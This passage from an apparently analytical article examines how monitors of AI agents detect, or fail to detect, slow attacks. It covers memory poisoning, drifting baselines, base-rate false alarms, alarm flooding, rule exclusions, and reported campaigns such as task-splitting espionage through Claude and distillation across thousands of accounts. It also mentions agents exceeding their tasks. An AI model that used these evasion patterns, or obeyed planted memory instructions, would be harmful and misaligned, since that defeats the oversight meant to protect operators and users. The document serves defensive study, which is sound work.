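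When an agent follows a poisoned note, the memory system may store a summary of that session, which creates another note recommending the same action. With the improved poison, between 37% and 63% of the retrievals that contained poison included such later copies. This is a form of baseline poisoning that needs no further work from the attacker. As forwarded invoices accumulate in the agent's history, a monitor that learns from that history would gradually start to classify forwarding them as normal.

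*MemoryDojo* runs longer than the other tests, but it does not test slow attacks in the sense used here. Its attacker takes one step, which a good check on incoming text might catch, and the experiment measures how long the effect lasts. In four of the five systems, the effect was weaker more than 30 sessions after the attack than in the first 10. A patient attacker would keep renewing the poison, but Yang and colleagues leave repeated poisoning to future work. They also tested no defences.

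*AgentLAB* has the opposite limitation, because its attackers take many steps but have at most 5 to 20 turns, depending on the attack. Such tests can show whether a detector combines several pieces of evidence. They show little about whether it would catch the agent described earlier, which lets its approval limit rise gradually from $200 to $5,000 over six months, because they don't test whether the detector can run for months without constant false alarms. *MemoryDojo*'s longest sequence would cover only three days for an agent that handles 20 sessions a day.

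### Measuring what each memory changes

Even if a poisoned note looks ordinary, a detector can estimate how it changes the agent's behaviour. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's state just before an action and lets the agent finish the task with all its retrieved notes. It then restores the saved state, rewrites one note to remove any suspicious instruction, and lets the agent finish again. The tools, random settings and other notes stay the same, so the difference between the two runs estimates the effect of that note.

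The comparison records four possible effects:

- The agent's next action changes.
- An attack that had succeeded now fails.
- A violation of the rules disappears.
- A task that had failed now succeeds.

Because agents behave somewhat randomly, the group repeats each pair of runs three times and takes the majority result.

Repeating the runs would be too slow for live use, since four retrieved notes would require four extra runs at every action. The group therefore uses the measurements to train a model that predicts the four effects from the task, the agent's steps so far and the retrieved notes. If any predicted effect is likely enough, another language model rewrites the note before the agent acts. Prediction and rewriting together add about 1.5 seconds and 986 tokens per task, and rewriting causes most of the delay. Repeating the runs live took roughly 20 times as long.

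In one test, leaving out the agent's earlier steps lowered a standard measure of detection (the area under the precision-recall curve) from 0.61 to 0.47, and shuffling them lowered it to 0.39. The same note can be harmless in one task and dangerous in another, so a filter that judges notes only when the agent stores them would miss some of the dangerous ones.

With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless notes, the model found 48% to 73% of the harmful ones, depending on the test and the agent. Only 3% to 11% of retrieved notes were harmful, so roughly 12% to 46% of flagged notes would be harmful. If errors on different notes were independent, an agent that retrieved four harmless notes would have at least one flagged about a third of the time.

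False alarms matter less here than in most of the systems described so far, because they trigger a rewrite instead of a call to a human. But when Pan and colleagues lowered the threshold until the system rewrote almost every note, the agents' task success rate collapsed. With thresholds chosen on separate data, three kinds of memory poisoning succeeded in 3% to 6% of cases, down from 20% to 77% without a defence. The agents also completed more of their tasks than they did under attack without a defence, but that comparison doesn't measure how rewriting affects an agent whose memory is clean.

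DriftGuard uses the agent's own behaviour without the suspect note as its reference. The live model stays fixed after training, so an attacker can't shift this reference by adding a little poison each day, as they could with a moving average. They could still look for wording that the model scores as harmless, but none of the three attacks was designed to do this.

Redundant notes are probably a bigger weakness. If two notes each tell the agent to forward invoices, removing either one changes nothing because the other has the same effect, so the training method would label both harmless. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that testing one note at a time misses interactions between notes. *MemoryDojo* suggests that redundant notes are common. With the improved poison, 20% to 53% of the poisoned retrievals contained both an original note and a later copy. Removing related notes as a group would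 help, although the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of notes.

The measurement also stops when the current task ends. A note might lead the agent to write a second note that causes harm a week later. That harm would happen after both runs, so the detector could respond only to a change in the current task.

### A moving baseline for a group of agents

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, come closest to the kind of monitoring used in factories. They monitor a group of agents that learn from one another. At each step, they ask every agent the same questions, measure how much the answers differ from those at other steps, and reduce the result to a single number for the group. A control chart raises an alarm when this number is too many standard deviations from its average over a reference period.

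The main experiment used five agents and 50 questions. Forty questions had permanent answers, and ten had answers that changed from time to time, such as the weather. Agents could learn the new answers only by asking one another. With a fixed baseline from steps 100 to 300, the chart soon raised repeated false alarms because the group kept learning. With a baseline updated to cover the latest 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within its limits.

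The group then made one agent hostile from step 400, so that it answered a growing share of questions with a planted phrase, up to 75%. When the rise took 10 steps, the updating chart raised several alarms in a row. Over 800 steps, the baseline moved with the attack and the chart raised few alarms. The slow attack also did more lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy, which partly recovered after the fast one.

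An updating baseline can detect a sudden, lasting shift only while the reference period still contains data from before the shift. After 200 steps in this experiment, the reference period contains only readings from after the shift, so the new behaviour counts as normal. CUSUM has the same weakness if its reference also moves, but with a fixed reference it accumulates the changes caused by legitimate learning.

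Helm and colleagues also prove that a slow enough attack can shift the group while raising the alarm rate by as little as the attacker likes. The attacker keeps the total number of planted answers constant and spreads them over more reference periods. If 400 planted answers are enough, an attacker could give 40 in each of 10 periods or 4 in each of 100. The second attack takes ten times as long but barely changes any one period. The proof covers shifts up to a certain size and assumes there are enough hostile agents.

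It also assumes that 400 planted answers have the same effect however thinly the attacker spreads them. That is doubtful because the agents in the experiment favoured recent memories, so correct answers from honest agents could gradually replace planted ones. A very slow attack might then stall, as one did on the busy website, where ordinary requests kept pulling the average back.

Larger simulations, in which a simple rule replaced the language model, suggest that the attack can still spread widely. In a network of 100,000 agents with about 1,000 contacts each, 100 hostile agents got their phrase into the memories of 57% of the others, and the chart raised no more alarms than in a clean network. Far fewer agents picked up the phrase when each had only nine contacts. When there were only 50 questions to learn about, a single hostile agent reached every other agent, but the alarm rate rose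 by 40% to 80% in networks of 1,000 or more agents. The hostile agents followed a preset schedule and did not try to adapt to the chart.

Helm and colleagues conjecture from these results that no monitor can accept all legitimate learning and also catch every slow attacker. This is plausible for a monitor that sees only how the answers change, because a gradual change doesn't show whether the new answers are true. But a defender often knows more. In the experiment, 40 of the 50 questions had answers that never changed, and the agents learned nearly all of them. A fixed baseline for those questions alone should raise few false alarms once the agents have learned the answers, and it would expose an attacker who tampered with them, however slowly. The attacker could then tamper only with the ten changing answers, which someone would have to check against information from outside the group.

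## False alarms in operation: base rates, records and surveys

Most of the changes a monitor flags will turn out to be innocent, and checking them against outside information takes someone's time. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that innocent flags predominate because attacks are rare. Even a very low error rate on honest activity can produce far more false alarms than there are attacks.

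Suppose a service runs a million agent sessions a day, of which ten are hostile. Its monitor catches 90% of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. That makes 9 true alarms among about 1,009, a precision of 0.9%. Catching all ten attacks would raise precision only to 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million, less than a hundredth of its current value.

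Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of sessions that are hostile. In the table, the monitor stays the same and only that share changes.

| Hostile sessions per million | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

A company that tests this monitor on data with 1% attacks will measure a precision of 90%, but the monitor's precision in service may be below 1%.

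Axelsson's example was a small computer installation that each day wrote a million log records and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only two-thirds of alarms would be real, even with perfect detection. He thought operators would stop trusting a monitor well before half of its alarms were false. His evidence came from places like power stations and paper mills, because nobody had yet run such an experiment in computer security.

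### Adding up evidence by user

Axelsson also noted that these figures depend on what counts as one event. This matters for detecting slow attacks, because a stateful monitor evaluates a week or month of a user's activity instead of a single session.

Suppose the million daily sessions come from 100,000 users, and ten of those users are attackers who each run one hostile session a day. In a week, the monitor raises about 7,000 false alarms and 63 true ones. The operator could flag a user after one, two or three alarms in that week:

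| Alarms needed to flag a user | Attackers flagged | Honest users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6,800 | 0.15% |
| 2 | 10 | 230 | 4% |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 66% |

With a one-alarm rule, precision looks worse than before, although the alarms are the same, because the 63 true alarms now count as only ten attackers. Requiring three alarms improves precision enormously, but only if false alarms are spread randomly among honest users. If all 7,000 instead come from 500 people whose jobs look suspicious, such as security testers, each of them sets off about 14 alarms a week. The three-alarm rule then flags all 500, and precision is 2%.

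The table also overstates the monitor's performance because it assumes that the test catches 90% of hostile sessions. A slow attacker designs each session to pass that test, so the monitor would have to add up suspicion scores across sessions instead of counting alarms.

Grouping by user reduces the number of tests from seven million a week to 100,000, but operators tend to add tests back. If they repeat the weekly test every day, each user has seven overlapping chances of a false alarm in a week. Testing daily and monthly totals as well adds more chances. If the average time between false alarms, γ, is one year for each history, 10,000 separate histories would produce about 27 false alarms a day.

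Many security teams already combine alerts in this way, under the name risk-based alerting. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues ran the first systematic test of the method in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), using eight sets of alerts from one company network and four test environments. They ranked each alert by its severity, its rarity, whether it broke a regular pattern, and how many other alerts and kinds of alert occurred on the same machine or account around the same time. On average, a real alert outranked a false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% when alerts were ranked by severity alone.

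If the scores follow two normal curves of equal width, an analyst using this ranking would have to read about 24% of the false alerts to find 90% of the real ones, compared with 68% using severity alone. But 24% of the false alerts could still be thousands a day.

The gain may also be smaller for slow attacks, because part of the score rises when alerts cluster in time, and a patient attacker spreads them out. Some of the rules Uetz and colleagues collected from practitioners add up risk over 30 days, but even these rules would miss an attack that triggers one alert every two months.

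### Records from working monitors

Few companies publish how many of their alarms were real. In October 2026 Snowflake, a cloud data company, did so for a detector that reads an AI agent's whole sequence of actions. Staff reviewed 610 sessions the detector had flagged. They confirmed 21 as misuse or an agent exceeding its task, and marked 2 more as candidates. Another 26 needed more context, and 561 were authorised work.

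Precision was therefore at least 3.4%, and would be 8% if every candidate and unresolved case were real. Much of the authorised work was security review, troubleshooting and permission checks, which involve the same actions as an attack. Snowflake found that neither the type of action nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing the context.

The record doesn't show how many attacks the detector missed, because people reviewed only the sessions it selected. All four numbers would be the same whether it had missed 20 attacks or 2,000. Snowflake warns that they do not measure accuracy in production. The numbers also don't give a false-positive rate, because calculating one requires the number of honest sessions the detector passed.

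To estimate how many attacks a monitor misses, someone has to review sessions that raised no alarm. If they find no attacks in a random sample of 3,000, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But if only ten sessions in a million are hostile, they would have to read about 300,000 to expect to find three, even if they recognised every attack. Staging attacks and counting how many the monitor catches takes far less work, but it tests only the attacks that staff think of.

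In another account of the work, Snowflake describes a trial on about 12,000 sequences of agent actions from its engineers. The detector flagged three people. One case was real: an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two were software development that resembled scanning a network. One in three is much better precision than 21 in 610, but it counts people instead of sessions, and with only three cases the true precision could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Three reasoning models also reviewed every sequence, including those the detector had passed, and people settled the models' disagreements. This is a better check for misses, although all three models could overlook the same problem, leaving no disagreement for people to settle.

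The company now processes about 18,000 sequences a day and flags fewer than 0.2%, or at most 36.

Salesforce, a business software company, reports even fewer alarms relative to its traffic. In the conference talk *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, two of its security staff, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026), report that a monitor reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts. The monitor compares each session's use of data with daily updated baselines for the user, the agent and the customer's organisation. It never reads the prompts, because they belong to customers.

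The monitor in *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* raises one alert for every 60,000 prompts. This ratio measures how much the monitor discards, so a detailed summary is wrong to call it a signal-to-noise ratio. It doesn't show whether the remaining alerts are real or the discarded sessions harmless, and an operator can get 30 alerts a day from any monitor by raising the threshold. Salesforce was still building a system to record which past alerts had been correct.

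OpenAI has published a similar count for its own coding agents. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of sequences of agent actions over five months, and none reached the highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations, or roughly seven a day, raised moderate alerts, many of them from staff testing the monitor. OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is some evidence about how often the monitor misses problems, which the other two companies' alarm counts can't provide. However, employees can report only what they notice, and a slow attack depends on going unnoticed.

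The best evidence about missed attacks comes from conventional computer security. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses 115 million network alerts from four years at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The centre's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were linked to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% correctly matched a detection rule but had an innocent explanation.

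The group also used detailed incident reports to look for attacks that the alerts had missed. Of the 11 successful attacks in those years, 4 were not detectable from the network alerts. A team can therefore receive tens of thousands of alerts a day and still miss more than a third of successful attacks. The alerts came from only one of the centre's tools, so other tools may have detected some of these four.

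Precision per alert is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. At 0.01%, there would have been over 11,000 alerts for 11 attacks. In one 2021 case, an attacker used a compromised server to try to log in to other machines, and that server alone set off more than 1,000 alerts.

### What security staff report

These records come from organisations with enough data to count their alarms. Many companies cannot yet do this for AI agents. In November 2026 the security company Abnormal AI published a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. IT Brew reported that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for their agents. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* adds that just over half typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve an anomaly. That figure covers all unusual behaviour, including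 people's. Respondents named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as the main obstacles to using more baselines.

Abnormal AI sells behavioural monitoring, so it benefits if companies believe they need better baselines. The survey answers are also hard to reconcile. Of the respondents, 87% said baselining was mostly or fully in operation at their organisation, yet only about half had baselines for AI agents. About 72% thought they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software accounts than from people, although more of them kept baselines for people's sign-ins. Some respondents were probably describing what their organisation intended to do.

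Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. One interviewee put the share of false alarms at 99% and said the team still had to look at them all. But most of these alarms were what analysts call benign triggers, where the rule works as intended and the activity is legitimate. For example, one customer sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data.

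This distinction may explain a disagreement in the research. In an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues, 18 security staff did not see false positives as a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that analysts don't blame the tool for benign triggers. When a monitor compares a system with its own past, almost every innocent alarm is likely to be a benign trigger, where the monitor correctly detects a change that has a good reason. Knowing the reason would remove such alarms, whereas detecting changes more accurately would not. One interviewee's team wasted effort on a flood of strange network traffic because nobody had told them about a newly installed security tool.

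### Whether false alarms make people miss attacks

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how the rate of false alarms affects judgement. Its 51 participants, recruited at a university, each judged 50 alarms about users who seemed to have logged in from two distant cities too quickly to have travelled between them. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

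Both groups caught about 85% of the real attacks, with no significant difference between them. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer. A median of 33% of the alarms it escalated were real, compared with 80% in the other group.

Much of that last difference comes from the different mix of true and false alarms. The first group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the second saw 7 true and 43 false. If the second group had judged each alarm as well as the first, its precision would still have fallen to about 40%, because it had many more false alarms to misjudge. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that false alarms made people's judgement worse. It also lasted less than an hour. The paper cites an earlier study of malicious emails in which people detected fewer attacks when 99% of messages were harmless, and the records above are closer to that level.

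Trained staff also misjudge alarms. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of a security centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right in 83% of cases but could rarely explain correctly why. If reviewers with that accuracy had judged Snowflake's 610 sessions, about 100 verdicts would have been wrong, five times the number of confirmed detections. When real attacks are this rare, measured precision can depend as much on the reviewers as on the monitor.

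### Analysts' hours

The time an alarm takes depends on how thoroughly someone investigates it. Participants in the controlled experiment took 21 seconds per alarm when 86% were false. At that speed, one person could look at the 1,009 daily alarms in the opening example in about six hours. At the four hours per alarm reported in Abnormal AI's survey, the same alarms would require about 500 people working eight-hour days. That estimate is too high for false alarms, because the four hours include fixing the problem. Still, a slow attack is hard to judge in 21 seconds, since the evidence may be spread over months of records.

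### Blocked honest users

If a service blocks every flagged session, its customers lose legitimate sessions to false alarms. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a user with ten sessions a day would lose between three and four a year. The limits of 1% and 0.5% in the earlier test of split requests would allow ten and five times as many.

Account bans are more serious because they can cut off someone's access entirely. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. The bans come from all of its detection methods, and no public breakdown shows how many involved an account's history.

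No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost access to AI services, repeats Anthropic's figures on appeals for the earlier period. Users filed 52,000 appeals and won about 1,700, which is 3.3% of appeals and 0.1% of bans. Neither figure is the share of honest users among those banned, because many banned accounts may belong to people who run hundreds of accounts and never appeal, and some honest users probably give up or don't know how to appeal.

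### Alarms ignored or switched off

Staff may also stop responding to alarms. In 2013, attackers stole customers' card details from the American retailer Target. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a detection tool that cost $1.6 million found the malware and raised an alarm. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but security staff had disabled that function. According to the same study, disabling it is common because most security teams distrust their tools too much to let them interrupt the business.

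More often, an analyst switches off only part of an alarm by adding an exclusion, which makes a rule ignore a particular program or account. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) traced nine years of changes to Sigma, a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added. Exclusions lasted just as long when no other rule in the collection covered the same method of attack.

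Each exclusion usually makes sense when someone adds it, but together they create gaps that an attacker can read about in a public file. Among exclusions that rely on a file's name or location, 64% would exempt any program that an ordinary user gave the right name. The Sigma rules check each log record separately, but exclusions can also create gaps in a stateful monitor. If an analyst excludes an agent's Monday reports because they always raise an alarm, an attacker can add a little to those reports every Monday.

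### Alarms triggered on purpose

In alarm flooding, an attacker triggers false alarms to exhaust the people who respond to them. Suppose a team can review 100 alarms a day and normally receives 90. If an attacker uses disposable accounts to trigger another 900, and the team picks alarms at random, each real alarm has only about a one-in-ten chance of being reviewed that day. If the monitor hands decisions to a human, a flood can also stop the system from working, as in the earlier *ConfGuard* test.

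A patient attacker could increase the number of alarms by only a few per cent a week, to avoid a suspicious jump, until the staff conclude that the threshold is too low. If the staff then raise the threshold so that honest activity causes one false alarm every four years instead of one a year, the largest expected loss from the refund thief described earlier doubles to about $14,400. The attacker could also repeat one harmless but suspicious action until an analyst adds an exclusion for it, then use that exclusion in the real attack.

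There seem to be no published cases of either method being used against an AI monitor, but the human weakness they rely on is well known. Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the advice that burglars should tamper with an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

Throttling, which merges repeated alarms from the same rule into one, makes it harder to flood analysts with alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules without throttling caused significantly more work for analysts, and that a security centre could apply this and other design principles without losing coverage. For slow attacks, the monitor should keep adding up evidence while it merges the alarms, or the attacker's later activity could go unnoticed after the first one. Throttling by account does little against an attacker with 900 accounts that look unrelated.

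### Staged review

The easiest way to reduce analysts' work is to put another test between the monitor and the analyst. If a second stage kept 90% of the true alarms in the opening example and dismissed 95% of the false ones, the 1,009 daily alarms would fall to about 58, of which 8 would be real. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 14%. Snowflake's detector works this way, with a small model screening every sequence of actions and a larger one examining only those the small model flags.

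The arithmetic assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently. If both read the same text, a convincing cover story may fool both. The second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so adding stages can reduce false alarms but can't recover missed attacks. A first stage that judges each session separately would discard most of a slow attack before it reached the larger model. It would be better for the first stage to escalate any user or agent whose total suspicion across sessions has grown, even if no single session looks bad.

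### Context about the assigned task

The second stage is much more useful if it has information the first lacked. In a three-week trial, Snowflake ran its detector on about 6,000 sessions by people whose job was to test the company's systems by attacking them. The detector initially found risky activity by every one of them. After it took account of what they had permission to test, it raised no alarms.

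That result shows how well context can remove benign triggers, but also how much the detector relies on it. The same permission might keep the detector from flagging a tester who secretly went beyond the agreed work. The trial would have been more informative if some participants had deliberately exceeded their permission, to test whether the detector still noticed. The task description also has to come from a source the attacker can't edit, such as a manager's approval.

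Many companies would first have to collect this information. At Salesforce, early logs recorded what had happened but not which user or agent caused it, so the security team could not tell a busy employee from a compromised agent. A security chief quoted by Help Net Security described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team might see such an agent's network traffic but not know which agent sent it.

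New agents have no history to provide context either. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* advises teams to expect unreliable alarms for an agent's first 14 days, so that analysts don't lose trust in the monitor. The advice is reasonable, but if analysts ignore those alarms altogether, an attack that starts in the first two weeks can become part of the baseline.

### Graded responses

Low precision matters less if the response to an alarm is cheap. Suppose each attack would cost $7,200 if nobody stopped it, the most the refund thief could expect to take. With a precision of 0.9%, each response prevents an average loss of about $64. Asking a customer to confirm a refund might cost $1, so it would be worth doing for every alarm, provided the attacker can't give the confirmation. A four-hour investigation at $50 an hour costs $200, which is too much. After the second stage raises precision to 14%, the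 average loss prevented is about $1,000 per alarm, and an investigation makes sense. Closing accounts automatically would still be a bad idea, because it would remove six honest users for every attacker.

Operators can also wait for more evidence before they act. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting times as an alternative to acting on every signal, which wastes money, or ignoring every signal, which makes the monitor pointless. Salesforce plans to use automatic shutdown only for sessions so far from normal that chance can't plausibly explain them, and only after staged attacks have shown that the monitor works.

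Waiting for more evidence works best against the slowest attacks. The refund thief takes $3.50 an hour, so another day of observation costs the shop $84, less than half the price of an investigation. The attack on the engine monitor could need only a few readings, so a safe response would be to hold the repair order until someone has inspected the engine.

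## Reports of slow attacks on deployed systems

Companies that disclose an attack on an AI system often don't say how long the attack had been running or what revealed it. Those two facts would show how well monitors detect slow attacks. The table lists what is known about the best-documented cases.

| Target | Known duration | What revealed the attack | Comparison with past behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
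| Gmail's spam filter | At least four attempts in a few months | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Google's cloud computers | Not disclosed | Sudden change in resource use | Yes |
| Memory of AI assistants | One click, with later effects | Suspicious prompts in links | No |
| About 30 organisations, attacked with Claude | At least several days | The attack's "sustained nature" | Possibly |
| Claude's answers, copied to train other models | Up to three months | Patterns across accounts | Only with normal use in general |
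| Users of deceptive dating apps | At least two weeks | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### False reports to a spam filter

Gmail's filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam, so spammers can try to retrain it. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts to do this between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

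This is the closest real counterpart to the experiments on baseline poisoning. Each false report is an ordinary click, and they do harm only in large numbers. But these spammers sent their reports in bulk rather than gradually. Bursztein doesn't say how Google noticed the four attempts, or whether any of them changed what the filter let through.

He recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply. By Kloft and Laskov's formula, this also limits how far an attacker can move an average. He also suggests running each new filter alongside the previous one on the same emails and comparing their decisions. Poisoned data that changes the filter only slightly at each retraining could pass this comparison every time. His third suggestion is a fixed set of test emails that every new filter must classify correctly. A slow attacker could still change how the filter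 treats any kind of spam that the test set leaves out.

Bursztein also describes the clearest public case of detection through changed behaviour. When the price of Bitcoin rose sharply in 2017, people tried to mine cryptocurrency on Google's cloud computers without paying, for instance by using stolen credit cards or hijacked customer accounts. Mining uses a computer very differently from most other work, so Google's anomaly detector picked up the change. A thief who used only a small share of each machine's capacity would have been harder to notice, but would also have mined much less.

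### Instructions planted in assistants' memory

Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to plant instructions in the assistants' memory. The prompts came from 31 companies, which hid them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combines a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, including some in health and finance. Free software made the buttons easy to add.

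The 60 days are the length of Microsoft's review. The attack itself takes one click, just as the attack in *MemoryDojo* takes one planted message, and only its effect is slow to appear. In Microsoft's invented example, a finance chief clicks a button on a blog and weeks later asks an assistant to compare cloud suppliers, and the assistant favours the company behind the button.

Microsoft advises security teams to find such links by searching for words like "remember" and "trusted source". This is signature detection, so it works only as long as companies keep using the same phrases. Microsoft's search tool also goes back at most 30 days, so it would miss a click from six weeks before a suspicious recommendation.

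Microsoft's count includes prompts whether or not an assistant obeyed them. The prompts' success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Someone could measure the prompts' effect by asking an assistant the same questions with and without its stored memories, much as *DriftGuard* does with an agent's notes.

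### An espionage campaign and 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real attack that resembles the experiments with split requests. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it attributes to the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers' software divided the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

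According to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. This suggests the evidence came from many requests together, but Anthropic doesn't identify the signal or say whether it compared the accounts' behaviour with their own history. It also doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took.

The attack was fast. At the busiest times, Claude carried out several operations a second, far more than a person could. It kept track of the work across sessions over several days, probably because the job took that long. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the attackers held back to stay below a threshold.

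Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied this group alongside others in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, using data on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to how skilled or dangerous they were. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number explains only about 7% of the variation in risk. The espionage group used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of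 100, but several low-risk accounts used more.

A monitor that only counted suspicious techniques would therefore have put the most dangerous group among much less dangerous ones. The stage of the attack was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move around inside a network they had already entered had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues expect this difference to fade as more attackers use AI at that stage. They think a better sign will be whether an attacker has built software that lets the model chain the steps by itself, which ATT&CK has no category for.

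These results apply only to accounts that already looked bad enough to ban. The study included no honest accounts, and a measure that can't rank attackers might still separate them from honest users. Selecting accounts this way can also make correlations look weaker than they would be among all users. Because it included no honest accounts, the study also can't show what share of Anthropic's alarms were real. Automated safeguards and human investigations found the accounts, but the study doesn't report how many each found.

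The selection also makes trends hard to interpret. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became better at finding dangerous accounts, the share could rise without any change in the attackers.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

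The longest campaigns on record were attempts to copy models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic and Google forbid others from distilling theirs without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

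A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless by itself. It became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in synchrony. Anthropic compared this traffic with other customers' normal use of its service. An account's own history would have helped little, because an account opened for the campaign has no earlier honest behaviour to compare.

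Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later campaigns in enough detail to estimate how busy each account was. The estimates in the last column assume that each company spread its requests evenly over its accounts.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
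| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

An account that makes 860 exchanges a day sends a request every 100 seconds around the clock, which a per-account limit might catch, while one that makes six a day looks like an occasional user. Moonshot's campaign collected almost 30,000 exchanges a day in total, and was slow only as measured by a monitor that watched each account separately.

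The text of Moonshot's requests would also have looked normal. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models. Because the questions were genuine, this is close to the situation in Sun and colleagues' proof.

Unlike the attackers in the proof, these attackers left traces that linked their accounts. Anthropic looks for irregular account data that point to services reselling access to Claude, and tries to work out which organisation is behind the traffic. It prefers this to banning accounts one at a time, because banned accounts are easy to replace. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July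 2026.

Two of the companies accused in February also appear in the later report. Moonshot's count rose from 3.4 million exchanges to over 23 million, and DeepSeek's from 150,000 to over 12 million. The companies may have expanded their campaigns, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising them.

Other providers have published less about how they detect such campaigns. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to extract the reasoning of Google's Gemini model. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time, but Google does not disclose what signal revealed it or how long it lasted. In a memo to a congressional committee, quoted by Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters, OpenAI accused people at DeepSeek of accessing its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from.

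### Why buy accounts instead of waiting?

None of these cases clearly involves an attacker who, like the refund thief or the attacker in the engine experiment, kept each step just small enough to pass a monitor and then waited. But attackers did study the defences. One AI developer sent Claude over 12,000 test requests, each using a different method to extract its reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped most of them, and the developer used the successful methods in a larger campaign. In another case in the same Anthropic report, a group linked to Russia had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer did. The assumption in laboratory experiments that attackers adapt therefore seems realistic, but these attackers adapted quickly and then worked at full speed.

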